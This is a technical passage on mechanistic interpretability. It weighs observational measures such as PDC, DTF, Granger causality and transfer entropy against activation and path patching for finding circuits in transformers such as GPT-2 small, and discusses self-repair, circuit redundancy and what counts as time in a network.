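The instrument filters out chance links with stability selection, which draws many random subsamples of the data, estimates the transfer entropy in each, and keeps an edge only if it appears in more than a set fraction of them. Chance links tend to appear in only some subsamples. But a link produced by a common input recurs as reliably as a real one, so stability selection cannot remove it. The surviving edges form a candidate circuit, which researchers then test with activation patching. They can also count the edges on which the candidate and a circuit found by intervention differ, a number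 called the structural Hamming distance.

Mechanistic Validity's *C07 — Granger Causality* describes the linear version. The analyst predicts a later target head's activation twice, first from the target's own state one layer earlier and then with the candidate source added. An F-test shows whether adding the source reduces the error variance by more than chance would explain. The method takes little compute and works on any recorded activations. If A and B appear to drive each other, that is a warning that a shared upstream cause probably drives both.

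The entry for the transfer entropy instrument in A07 says that it does not establish true causation, because observation cannot distinguish causation from confounding by unobserved variables, and concludes that the result "must be validated interventionally". The Granger causality entry says that its instrument does not establish causal necessity, because common inputs from the residual stream can produce the same score. Mechanistic Validity's *C03 — Transfer Entropy* adds that a high transfer entropy score may reflect only noise that passes from one module to another and has no bearing on the task. Mechanistic Validity's *Information-Theoretic Evidence* describes a module that receives information about the task but never passes it on. Such a module can share a great deal of information with the output without affecting it.

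C03 also makes the stronger claim that when two heads are correlated because they read from the same position in the residual stream, transfer entropy identifies which one informs the other. This cannot be true in general, because transfer entropy and Granger causality are equivalent for Gaussian signals, and C07 concedes that shared input from the residual stream can make Granger causality results misleading.

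The entries also give different accounts of which quantity the instrument calculates. A07, C03, C07 and Mechanistic Validity's *C08 — Observational Causal Sensitivity Estimation* all refer to the same script. A07 describes it as conditional mutual information with stability selection. C08 describes it as the squared gradient of the target with respect to the source, multiplied by the source's natural variance, or as the share of the target's variance that a regression on the source explains. The gradient version requires access to the network's internal calculations as well as recordings. C08 also states that its scores cannot separate direct from indirect effects, which is something conditional mutual information is meant to do.

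The 40 prompts in A07's example command are also far too few if each supplies one observation. For a head in the last layer of GPT-2 small, the formula requires the analyst to account for at least 131 other heads in earlier layers.

### How an analyst would apply PDC

PDC needs a time series for every module. An analyst could adapt EEG practice to GPT-2 small, with tokens as the time steps.

The analyst would first choose the modules. EEG researchers often limit the number of channels because each added channel sharply increases the number of coefficients in a VAR model. *Defecting or Not Defecting*, a study of people playing cooperative games, used only 12 brain regions, six for each player, mainly for this reason. *The EEG Split Alpha Peak* says that for the DTF, the model order times the number of channels must be several times smaller than the number of samples. With all 144 heads and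 an order of 8, the product is 1,152, so a recording of 100,000 tokens meets this rule, being about 87 times larger. Data are easier to get from a network than from a brain because the analyst can always run more text.

The analyst then has to reduce each head's output vector to one signal or a few. Li and colleagues use the vector's length, which measures how strongly a head acts but not what it writes. If a head marked one word as singular and the next as plural with equal strength, its signal would not change. The analyst could instead use the three directions in which the vectors vary most, but tripling the number of signals would require nine times as many coefficients. *ASCT*, a set of practical guidelines for the DTF, recommends normalising the signals before estimation.

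The analyst runs text through the model and records its signals. GPT-2 small accepts at most 1,024 tokens at a time, so 100,000 tokens fill 97 complete windows. The fit has to skip the first eight tokens of each window if the autoregressive model is of order 8, because it needs the signals from the eight preceding tokens to make each prediction. The analyst could also record the model while it generates text, as *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs* (2026) did over 100 tokens for a different kind of analysis.

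A modern computer can fit the model in seconds, since least squares with 1,152 past values behind each prediction takes about 130 billion multiplications. Choosing the model's order is harder. *ASCT* warns that Akaike's and similar criteria can disagree or show no clear minimum. It suggests an order of about 7 for EEG at 128 samples per second, because a model of order p can describe p/2 rhythms in each signal and an EEG usually has two to four. Nobody knows how many rhythms to expect from an attention head, so the analyst would have to try several orders and see whether the map changes.

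The next step is to test which values are significant. *Corticomuscular interactions during different movement periods in a multi-joint compound movement*, which applied PDC to brain and muscle signals, used 200 surrogate data sets for this. The analyst should also run the whole procedure on shuffled recordings, which contain no real influence. *Computational Inference of Neural Information Flow Networks* did this with brain recordings from six birds. PDC found only two links in total in the shuffled data from five of the birds, but 41 in the shuffled data from the sixth.

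The significant values then become arrows in a graph. *Abnormal EEG Complexity and Functional Connectivity of Brain*, a study of stroke patients, averaged PDC over frequencies from 1 to 45 cycles per second and used a threshold of 0.225 to draw arrows between 20 electrodes. The threshold was the mean PDC between stretches of the recordings from different times. Values often exceed their own mean by chance, so a threshold set this way would be far too lenient for all the pairs of heads in GPT-2 small. Averaging over all frequencies also discards what sets PDC apart, the information about how influence varies with frequency. Separate graphs for slow and fast influence would preserve it.

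Finally, the analyst checks selected arrows by intervention. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a suitable method, path patching, which replaces what module i passes to module j while every other module still receives i's real output. The method then measures the change in a score calculated from the network's output. To check a PDC arrow, the analyst should also measure the change in j itself, because the output may stay the same if other modules compensate. The sample should include some pairs without an arrow so that the check can also find missed links.

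### Does the map save computing?

Heads in the same layer do not feed one another, so only pairs in different layers need checking. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives 9,504 such pairs. Patching needs a separate forward pass (a run of the network from input to output) for every pair and every prompt, or about 950,000 passes for 100 prompts. If the graph also includes the small feedforward networks, the network's input and output, and the three separate inputs that each head receives, there are 32,491 edges to patch per prompt. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found that patching every edge took too much computation even in GPT-2 small. If a map from recordings narrowed the 9,504 pairs to the 500 most promising, 100 prompts would take only 50,000 passes.

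But Syed and colleagues also introduced a much cheaper way to screen the edges, called edge attribution patching. It estimates the effect of patching an edge from a derivative:

effect ≈ (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

Here e is the activation that passes along the edge, and L measures performance on the task, such as how much higher the model scores "Mary" than "John". The derivative is the rate at which L changes for small changes in e. If the corrupted prompt changes an activation from 2 to 5 and the derivative is 0.1, the estimated effect is 0.3. Two forward passes give the clean and corrupted activations, and one backward pass, the calculation also used in training, gives the derivatives for all edges.

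Each pair of prompts therefore requires three passes, as *MINAR* (2026) also explains, regardless of the number of edges. For 100 pairs, that is 200 forward and 100 backward passes, compared with 950,000. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) scored all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small on 100 examples in 1.6 seconds on a single GPU.

The estimates can be poor because the formula assumes that the network responds linearly to changes from the clean activation, and it may not. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates explained only 27 per cent of the variation in the effects of real patching. In two of three tasks, the method still recovered known circuits better than an earlier automated method based on real patching. The formula also fails when the score's derivative is zero at the clean activations, as it is for one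 common measure of the change in a model's predictions.

Zhang and Wang found that the estimates for GPT-2 small had a median error of 5.1 per cent for attention heads but 42.1 per cent for the residual stream. In the task with Mary and John, one head had the seventh-largest real effect but ranked 27th by its estimate. Adding a second-derivative term, which accounts for some of the curve, raised it to 12th. Zhang and Wang also use this term to flag unreliable estimates, and calculate that correcting only those would bring the total time to about 1.9 seconds. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) instead patch a small sample of components and use the errors they find to adjust the other estimates. On a single prompt, this lowered the error by up to 26 per cent compared with using the same computing time to patch the components with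 the largest estimates.

Syed and colleagues advise researchers to run edge attribution patching first and then test the remaining edges with real patching. Supporters of maps built from recordings intended them for the same first step. Edge attribution patching has the advantage that it uses gradients to approximate the effect of an intervention, while PDC measures prediction.

| Method | Passes through GPT-2 small | Needs a task and paired prompts | Works on stored activations alone |
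|---|---|---|---|
| Patching every pair of heads | 9,504 forward per prompt, plus a clean and a corrupted run | Yes | No |
| Edge attribution patching | 2 forward and 1 backward per pair of prompts | Yes | No |
| PDC or DTF | 1 forward over a long text | No | Yes |

Recordings therefore save no computing when researchers have already chosen a task, because a pass over 100,000 tokens processes far more text than a few hundred passes over short prompts. Statistical measures are also not the only methods that can work from a single forward pass. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes another, ACC++, which traces the flow of information by analysing the weights that determine where each head attends.

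The case for using recordings is stronger when there is no task, because edge attribution patching needs a score and pairs of prompts. However, the product of squared gradient and natural variance in C08 needs neither, and an analyst could calculate it for every pair of heads with one backward pass from each target. In GPT-2 small, 132 heads have other heads in earlier layers, so a general map would take about 132 backward passes over the text. That is more computation than PDC needs, but far less than patching every pair.

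The clearest remaining advantage of PDC and the DTF is that they don't require access to the network. A company might give an outside auditor stored activations but not the model, or it might keep the logs of a model whose weights it has deleted. The auditor or company could then fit a VAR model to the recordings but couldn't use gradients or patching. Such cases are probably rare, because anyone who can record activations can usually run the model as well. They also make it impossible to check the map by intervention, as Mechanistic Validity requires.

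## The case that prediction is not cause and that interventions are needed

Supporters of maps made from recordings accept that interventions have to confirm them. PDC's inventors defend the measure as useful but hold that it describes prediction, not cause in the strict sense. A more radical objection is that researchers can set every activation in a trained network, so they can test any influence directly and have no need to infer it from recordings. The inventors' view doesn't by itself justify that conclusion, because it applies equally to brains, where researchers often have only recordings.

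### What PDC's inventors claim for it

Baccalá and Sameshima call the relations they find "Granger-causal" and not simply causal because unrecorded signals can produce false links and because the analysis relies on observation without intervention. They still consider the analysis worthwhile where intervention is impossible, as in their study of sunspots and melanoma, or undesirable, as in human physiology, since it can offer clues about the dynamics behind the recordings. Intervention is neither impossible nor undesirable in a trained network that an analyst can run.

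Recordings can mislead even when no signal is missing. PDC and the DTF depend only on the signals' spectra, and different mechanisms can produce the same spectrum. Suppose one signal is x(n) = w(n) + 0.5w(n−1) and another is x(n) = 0.5w(n) + w(n−1), where w is Gaussian noise with variance 1. Both have a variance of 1.25 and a covariance of 0.5 between neighbouring steps, so no recording can tell them apart. But a disturbance has its main effect immediately in the first and one step later in the second. Model fitting always returns the first, minimum-phase version. With several signals, this ambiguity causes the wrong links that nonminimum-phase systems can produce. An experimenter who could inject a disturbance could tell from the response which version is correct.

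Baccalá and colleagues, who introduced PDC, also proposed more careful vocabulary. They find the usual terms, "effective" and "functional" connectivity, confusing, partly because a hidden stimulus that drives two brain regions can make them functionally connected even if they have no anatomical link. "Granger causality" is ambiguous too, since researchers have disagreed about whether PDC or the DTF expresses it in the frequency domain when there are more than two signals. Baccalá and colleagues therefore use "Granger connectivity" for the direct links that PDC measures and "Granger influentiability" for the reachability that the DTF measures.

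A link is direct-active if its PDC is above zero, and indirect-active if its PDC is zero but its DTF is not. In a loop where signal 1 drives 2, 2 drives 3, and 3 drives 1, the DTF is above zero for all six ordered pairs, because activity from any signal reaches every other. PDC is above zero only for the three direct links, so it shows which way activity travels around the loop. The link from 2 to 1 is indirect-active because it runs through 3. Both terms are meant in the Granger sense, so they describe a model's predictions.

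### A message that travels against the larger influence

Researchers often read a larger Granger influence in one direction as a sign that information flows that way. Venkatesh and Grover (2015), in *Is the direction of greater Granger causal influence the same*, compare this with the game of 20 Questions. One player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Information about the object flows from the first player to the second, but the second player's questions largely determine what the first player says next.

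Their formal example is a communication scheme that Schalkwijk and Kailath devised in the 1960s. Alice wants to send Bob a number M over a noisy channel, and Bob can reply over a noiseless one. Alice first sends M. Bob takes the noisy value he receives as his estimate and sends it back. In each later round i, Alice sends the error in Bob's latest estimate, and Bob adds 1/i of what he receives to that estimate.

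Suppose M is 10 and the noise in the first round is +2. Bob's estimate is 12, so Alice next sends −2. If the noise is now −1, Bob receives −3, adds half of it to 12 and gets 10.5. Alice then sends −0.5. After i rounds, Bob's estimate equals M plus the average of all the noise so far, so it converges on M.

Each of Alice's later transmissions equals her previous one minus the latest change in Bob's estimate. In the example, Bob's estimate changed by −1.5, so Alice's transmission rose from −2 to −0.5. The pasts of both signals therefore determine her next transmission exactly. Venkatesh and Grover measure Granger influence by dividing the variance of the prediction error when the other signal is left out by the variance when it is included. From Bob to Alice the divisor is zero, so the influence is infinite. From Alice to Bob it is finite, because noise in the channel makes Bob's estimates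 partly unpredictable. Generalised PDC cannot exceed 1, but from Bob to Alice it would approach 1 as the unpredictable part of her signal shrank.

Venkatesh and Grover also find the reversal when Bob's return channel is noisy but less so than Alice's channel, and when the message changes over time, which makes both signals stationary. Earlier critics of Granger causality had pointed to hidden sources and measurement noise, which better recordings might fix. In Venkatesh and Grover's examples, the larger influence runs opposite to the message even if the analyst measures both influences perfectly.

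*Information Flow in Computational Systems* (2019), which extends this work, narrows the conclusion. In the 2015 argument, "information flow" meant only, in an intuitive sense, the direction in which someone communicates a message. The later definition applies to a particular message, M. A link carries information about M if its signal depends on M, alone or in combination with other signals sent at the same time. After the first round, Alice's transmissions contain only the noise in Bob's estimate and reveal nothing about M by themselves, but adding her −0.5 to Bob's 10.5 gives exactly 10.

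By this definition, both links carry information about M. The amount on Alice's link starts high and declines, while the amount on Bob's link grows as his estimate improves. Bob's transmissions add nothing about M to what Alice has already sent, but hers do add to what he has sent. Both asymmetries correctly suggest that Alice is the source. However, an analyst has to know what the message is to find them, which PDC does not require. Knowing the message is easier in a trained network than in a brain, since the analyst can choose prompts that differ in a single fact. *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (2021) compares the information flow on each edge of a trained network with the effect of intervening on that edge.

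The influence that Granger causality finds in this example is real. Bob's estimates determine what Alice sends, so altering them on the way back would change her next transmission. The mistake is to infer that whoever has the larger influence is the source of the message. The same mistake is possible in recurrent networks, or in a transformer that generates text, because both contain feedback. Within a single pass through a transformer, later layers cannot affect earlier ones, so the direction of influence is known.

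### Information transfer and causal effect

Lizier and Prokopenko (2010), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, separate two questions that researchers often merge. One is how much knowing the source helps to predict the target's next state. The other is how much changing the source would alter that state. They call the answer to the first information transfer and measure it with transfer entropy. They call the answer to the second causal effect and measure it with a quantity that Ay and Polani had introduced, also under the name "information flow":

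causal flow from A to B = Σ p(s) p(a|ŝ) p(b|â,ŝ) log₂ [ p(b|â,ŝ) / Σₐ′ p(a′|ŝ) p(b|â′,ŝ) ]

The first sum runs over all values of s, a and b, where s stands for the target's other direct causes. A hat marks a value that the experimenter sets instead of observing. The fraction divides the probability of b under a particular setting of A by its average probability over A's settings. If the setting doesn't affect the probability of b, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

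Fixing the other causes matters because causes can act in combination. Suppose A and S are independent coin flips, and B is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. If the experimenter changes A while S varies freely, B is still 1 half the time, so the measured flow from A to B is 0 bits. If the experimenter also fixes S, A determines B and the flow is 1 bit.

Lizier and Prokopenko compared the measures on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 and all update at once. Each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. They ran 10,000 cells for 600 steps under a rule that produces a repeating background with small patterns, called gliders, moving across it. The table gives the average influence of each cell on its right-hand neighbour.

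| Measure | Bits |
|---|---|
| Transfer entropy, given the target's last 16 states | 0.080 |
| The same, also given the target's other neighbour | 0.193 |
| Transfer entropy given the other neighbour and only the target's last state | 0.521 |
| Causal flow | 0.523 |

Most of the difference comes from the background. It repeats so regularly that a cell's last 16 states are enough to predict its next one, so its neighbour adds no information and the transfer entropy is close to zero. Changing the neighbour would still change the cell. In the gliders, the pattern breaks and the neighbour adds information, so transfer entropy is higher there. Causal flow is about as strong in the background as in the gliders, because the same rule operates everywhere.

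Transfer entropy also indicated influence from cells two places away, which cannot affect the target in a single step. Those cells were only correlated with the nearer cells, and their apparent influence disappeared when Lizier and Prokopenko accounted for the nearer ones.

The close match between 0.521 and 0.523 shows that recordings can sometimes give nearly the right causal answer. Lizier and Prokopenko attribute the match to three conditions. The analysis must include exactly the past states of the target that affect its next state, the recording must contain every combination of the causes, and the source must be independent of the other causes. In this automaton, the source is nearly independent, sharing only 0.01 bits of information with the other causes. The second condition matters because a recording contains no evidence about combinations that never occur. If a short circuit starts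 a fire only near flammable material, and nobody has ever observed the two together without some other source of ignition, transfer entropy cannot reveal the short circuit's effect.

The distinction also applies to linear measures, because Barnett, Barrett and Seth proved in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* that the two approaches coincide for Gaussian signals. The numerical results do not transfer, because cells that are 0 or 1 are far from Gaussian. The conditions would be difficult to meet in a transformer. Its attention heads all read from the same residual stream, so their outputs are unlikely to be independent, and 144 heads have far more combinations of activations than any text could produce.

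Lizier and Prokopenko recommend measuring causal flow first, wherever possible, to establish which links exist. Transfer entropy can then describe how the system uses those links to compute. The approach in the previous section used the reverse order, starting with a map from recordings and then testing it with interventions. If Lizier and Prokopenko's advice were applied to a trained network, PDC and the DTF would come after the causal links had been established, to show which of them carry new information on ordinary text and at what frequencies.

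### Setting activations directly

McGrath and colleagues treat a trained network as a completely known causal model, which researchers in most other fields lack. A network is still hard to understand because it has an enormous number of weights with no obvious meaning, and nobody is sure which units to analyse.

Interventions can also show whether a module uses the information it receives, which recordings leave open. *Information Flow in Computational Systems* describes a case where a recorded part and an unrecorded part both supply what a receiver needs, but the receiver uses only the unrecorded part. Because the recorded signals fully account for the output, observation alone would probably never reveal the hidden part, whereas cutting its connection would change the output immediately.

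Activation patching is the most common intervention of this kind. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes it as three runs of the network. In the clean run, the network processes the original prompt, such as the earlier one that ends "John gave a drink to", and the researcher stores all activations. In the corrupted run, it processes a version without the relevant clue, such as one with "Mary gave" in place of "John gave", which makes "John" the natural answer. In the patched run, the researcher copies one module's activation from one of these runs into the other and runs the rest of the network with that change.

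Suppose the score is how much more strongly the model predicts "Mary" than "John", and it is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. Noising copies a head's corrupted activation into the clean run. If this lowers the score to 1, the head was needed for part of the answer. Denoising copies the clean activation into the corrupted run and tests whether the head is sufficient to restore the answer. The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, noising one of them changes nothing, but denoising one restores the answer fully. If the answer needs both heads, noising one removes the answer, but denoising one changes nothing.

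Activation patching lets a change spread along every route. Path patching isolates the direct route from a module i to a later module j:

1. Run the clean and corrupted prompts and store every activation.
2. Take the clean residual stream where j reads it, subtract i's clean output and add i's corrupted output. All the modules between i and j keep their clean outputs.
3. Calculate j's output from this altered input. The change in it is i's direct effect on j.
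4. Run the clean prompt again with j's output set to the new value, let the later modules respond, and measure the change in the score.

McGrath and colleagues define the corresponding effects on an output Y:

total effect = Y(u | do(Z = z′)) − Y(u)

direct effect = Y(u | do(Z = z′, M = m(u))) − Y(u)

Here u is the prompt, and "do" marks values that the researcher sets. Z is the activation under study, z′ is its new value, and M is all the other activations. To measure the direct effect, the researcher holds M at m(u), its normal values for that prompt.

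Direct effects correspond roughly to PDC, and total effects to the DTF. In the earlier chain of signals with an opposing direct link, raising signal 1 by one unit has a direct effect of −0.4 on signal 3 and an indirect effect of +0.4 through signal 2, so the total effect is 0. Likewise, PDC was nonzero for the direct link, while the DTF was zero. Unlike PDC, the direct effect is in the target's units and does not change if signal 1 gains more targets.

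When researchers can run a network, interventions seem to leave little need to infer causes from recordings. Edge attribution patching has also weakened the argument that interventions take too much compute. The remaining question is whether interventions are reliable enough to serve as the standard.

### Networks that repair themselves

McGrath and colleagues tested a language model with 7 billion weights and 32 layers on 1,209 prompts that required factual knowledge, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they calculated how much the attention part added directly to the score of the model's preferred next token. They then replaced that part's output with its output on other prompts and measured how far the score fell. For most prompts and layers, it fell by less than the direct contribution, even though removing an important part ought to lower the score by at least that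 much, and perhaps more if later parts depend on it.

Later layers compensated for the ablation. In McGrath and colleagues' examples, removing one layer's attention output made a later attention layer contribute more to the correct answer. They called this the Hydra effect. Some late feedforward layers, which normally lower the score of the preferred token, also lowered it less after an ablation.

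The effect was strongest in the middle and later-middle layers. At layer 23, compensation explained 92 per cent of the variance in the changes after ablation. In the layers where both kinds of compensation were strongest, together they restored about 70 per cent of the lost score, so removing a layer that contributed 10 points would lower the score by only about 3. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, so the compensation must have a cause other than dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected. McGrath and colleagues could not identify that cause.

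A small effect after ablation is therefore weak evidence that a part is unimportant. The direct effect avoids this problem because it is measured with all other activations held at their normal values, so later layers cannot compensate. Researchers can also remove a module together with its likely backups, but GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 groups of three, so testing every group soon becomes impractical. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, avoid testing every group by using partial interventions, which turn the choice of components into a continuous problem that an algorithm can solve efficiently.

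### Results that depend on the intervention

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, shows how much the replacement value can matter. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered ten two-choice questions about capital cities. Yavuz selected 12 feedforward neurons whose removal had a large effect. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for rephrased and new questions.

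When Yavuz instead gave the 12 neurons the values they took on other capital questions, almost nothing changed. Their activations were nearly constant, with a typical deviation of 0.12 around a typical size of 2.53. The model depended on the neurons having roughly their usual values, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city. A zero ablation with a random control would have made them look like part of a circuit for recalling capitals.

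A circuit's score also depends on how researchers test it. They usually disable everything outside the circuit and check whether the model still performs the task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares two versions of this test. One keeps only the connections that the search selected, while the other keeps every outgoing connection of any module that has at least one selected connection. The looser version raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

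### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

The same work also tested whether a behaviour has a single circuit. The models had to copy a sequence. After "A B C D", for example, they saw "A B C" again and had to produce "D". The researchers varied only how common the tokens were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They searched for a circuit three times under each condition in each of five models, which had 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, and obtained 75 circuits.

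The circuits contained different connections, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. These differences do not establish that the models process rare and common tokens differently, because connections found only for one band also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core that most bands shared recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one band also gave different circuits, because the search removes connections one after another, and when several routes can do the same job, small differences determine which one it keeps.

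A control experiment makes it less likely that the tests were too insensitive. The researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that six of them used different components for each rule. The same test procedure then detected the difference. The tests could still have missed very small effects, or specialisation at particular token positions.

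Yavuz found similar redundancy among individual neurons. The models answered questions that required two steps, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. For each question, Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 neurons with the same neurons' activations on a question about only the first step. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "France", for 28 of 32 combinations of model and question. Replacing the activations of random neurons never had this effect.

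Twelve neurons form 4,096 possible subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. A few neurons were often enough to switch the model's preference, and in 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's initial preference was weak and in 4 of the other 13, although Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results. Activations from unrelated questions also weakened the correct answer considerably, so part of the effect was general disruption rather than transfer of the intermediate answer.

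### Do these problems favour recordings?

Self-repair is the one problem that recordings avoid, because they leave the network intact. But a recording cannot reveal a backup that stays inactive until another part fails. Measuring direct effects also avoids the distortion from self-repair, and removing several parts at once can expose the backup.

The other problems affect both approaches. A VAR model fitted to activations on news articles may differ from one fitted to activations on computer code, just as a circuit can depend on its prompts. Given enough data, least squares returns one set of coefficients rather than 75 different circuits, but that set is unique only for the chosen signals and model order. If two heads can each supply the same information, the network has two routes, even though the fit returns a single set of coefficients.

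Interventions and PDC also produce different kinds of error. When a researcher changes an activation and the output changes, the intervention caused that effect for that prompt and replacement value, though researchers may dispute what the result means for the network's normal operation. A PDC arrow can indicate an effect where none exists. Interventions are therefore the better standard for causal claims about a network that researchers can run, and their flaws are a reason to use more varied interventions rather than return to inference from recordings.

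An activation that never varies cannot help to predict anything, so PDC would show no influence from Yavuz's neurons for capital cities. Setting those neurons to zero would appear to contradict that result, but replacing their values with others from the same kind of text would agree with it, because PDC and replacement both test whether the activation's normal variation makes a difference downstream. A fair test of PDC or the DTF should therefore take replacement values from the text used for the recordings.

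## What counts as time when the signals come from a network

PDC and the DTF measure delayed influence and count the delay in time steps. An EEG recorder supplies these steps by sampling all the electrodes at regular intervals. A trained network has no such recorder, so the analyst must choose which sequence to treat as time. The candidates are the steps of a recurrent network, the layers of a transformer and the tokens of a text.

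A VAR model needs a sequence in which every signal has a value at every step and influence takes at least one step to pass from one signal to another. The model has no coefficient for zero-lag influence, which acts within a single step. The effects of that influence may appear in other coefficients instead, which can produce false links between signals.

### Recurrent steps

A simple recurrent network meets both requirements. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained such networks to imitate processes that jump at random between a few hidden states. In their main experiments, 150 units received 100 fresh random numbers at every step and followed the rule:

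h(n) = ReLU(W h(n−1) + U x(n))

Here h(n) lists the units' activations, x(n) is the input, W and U are matrices of weights, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each unit has an activation at every step and can affect another unit only at the next step. If no value fell below zero, this rule would be a VAR model of order 1, with W as its coefficient matrix and the input's contribution as the innovations.

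The activity also has a rhythm that a frequency measure could describe. With random input, it moved around closed orbits, lingering in some regions and passing quickly between them. Without input, it settled at a fixed point, where there is no variation to predict.

Recurrent networks with several layers are more complicated, because the same wiring can run on different schedules. *The streaming rollout of deep networks* (Fischer, Köhler and Pfeil, 2018) compares these schedules. On the usual schedule, each input passes through all the layers within one time step, so most influences between layers have no lag. Only connections that close a loop carry signals into the next step. Any network can instead run on a streaming schedule, where every connection takes one step, so every influence has a lag equal to the number of connections it crosses.

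Switching a trained network to the streaming schedule may change the function it computes if some connections skip layers. A signal on the short route then arrives before the matching signal on the long route, so the network combines values from different moments.

### Layer depth

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) call a token's path through a transformer's layers vertical and the path from token to token at a single layer horizontal.

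Mechanistic Validity's formula for Granger causality treats layers as time steps and predicts a head's value partly from that same head's value one layer earlier. In an ordinary transformer that earlier value doesn't exist, because a head in layer 5, for example, has a value only at step 5.

The residual stream does have a value after every layer, so each of its coordinates forms a series. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) recorded it at the last token of each of 1,000 text samples in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 32 layers. They took a reading before the attention part and another before the feedforward part of each layer, which gave 64 steps for each of 4,096 coordinates. Correlations between neighbouring steps were above 0.8 even in the earliest layers.

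Fernando and Guitchounts also plotted each coordinate's value against its rate of change. The curves averaged 10.7 turns over the 64 steps, about one every six steps, but made almost none with the layers in shuffled order. The values may therefore oscillate with depth in ways that PDC or the DTF could analyse.

When layers are the time steps, they cannot also be the signals, so an arrow would run from one coordinate of the residual stream to another, not from layer 5 to layer 9. Individual coordinates often have no clear meaning, and 4,096 of them would require almost 17 million coefficients for each lag.

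The series are also very short. In the 12-layer example from *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (2026), each token passes through only 13 states, whereas the earlier EEG example had 720 samples per channel. Repeated prompts can make up for this, much as repeated trials do in an EEG experiment. With 1,000 prompts, an analyst has 1,000 examples of the step from layer 5 to layer 6.

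A VAR model uses the same coefficients at every time step, but each layer of a network has its own weights, so the rule that produces the next state changes from layer to layer. The analyst could fit a separate matrix to each transition, but would then have no constant set of coefficients from which to calculate an ordinary PDC spectrum.

Looped language models come closer to solving this problem. They run the same block of layers several times before producing a token, so each layer produces a value in every loop, using the same weights each time. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four of these models for 128 loops on 256 maths problems. In three of them, each layer's output quickly approached a fixed point and then barely changed between loops, while in the fourth, Ouro, the outputs kept drifting.

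Neither pattern suits a VAR model, because drift violates stationarity and a constant signal cannot help predict anything. *Solve the Loop* (2026) shows that, under certain conditions, the distance from the fixed point shrinks by at least a constant factor in every loop. If each loop halves the distance, less than a thousandth remains after ten loops. Only the first few loops would then contain much to analyse, although an analyst could again combine data from many prompts.

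Designers disagree about whether looped models should settle. According to *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026), some train models to reach a fixed point and use many loops, while others keep the number of loops small and fixed. The second approach avoids a long stretch of constant values but produces a very short time series. Looping does not remove zero-lag influence, because the layers still run one after another within each loop.

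### Token steps

If tokens are the time steps, every head and layer produces a time series with a value at each token. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) built such series in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* by recording the length of each head's output vector over 100 generated tokens, using prompts from six kinds of task. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) applied much the same procedure to maths problems in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*.

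Both groups used integrated information decomposition instead of PDC or the DTF. This method measures how much information two heads' present values give about their next values, and separates the information the heads share from the information only the pair together provides. The groups' scores do not show which head drives the other.

An analyst can record activations after the model has finished writing. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) lets a model generate up to 512 tokens, then runs the prompt and answer through it in a single pass and stores the state at each position. Each position depends only on itself and earlier positions, so the second pass reproduces the original activations apart from small rounding differences.

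Influence on this time axis takes three routes. In the first, what layer 2 adds to the residual stream reaches layer 5 at the same token, so the influence has zero lag.

Attention provides the second route, from earlier tokens to later ones. In GPT-2 small, the lag can be up to 1,023 tokens. Information still moves only upwards through the layers, so layer 3 can affect layer 9 at a later token, but attention cannot carry anything from layer 9 back to layer 3.

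The third route is the generated token, which lets late layers affect early ones with a lag of one step. This route carries little information per step. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so each generated token carries less than 16 bits.

Influence through the chosen token is also abrupt. If the model always picks the most probable token, a small change in the last layer has no effect through this route until it changes which token is picked, and then every layer receives a different input. Jaca and colleagues slightly altered the vectors that represent a prompt and found that the resulting runs separated in irregular jumps. Changes in the chosen token are a plausible explanation for these jumps.

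This feedback exists only when the model generates text. Suppose an analyst records a model while it reads a news article. At each token, the last layers contain a prediction of the next token, which is often correct. Activity in the last layers may therefore help to predict activity in the first layer one step later, and PDC could show an arrow from the last layers to the first. That arrow would be false, because the article was already written and the model cannot change it. Training makes this error likely because it aims to make the last layers good at predicting the next token.

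Longer time steps increase zero-lag influence. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025), for example, models how a network's state changes from sentence to sentence, so all influence between words in the same sentence falls within one step. Faes, Erla and colleagues (2013), in *A framework for assessing frequency domain causality in physiological time series*, explain that zero-lag effects appear in real recordings when the sampling is slower than the influence. EEG researchers can often sample faster. In a transformer, the only steps finer than tokens are the layers, and each head is in only one layer, so it has no earlier values on that time axis.

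### How zero-lag influence misleads PDC

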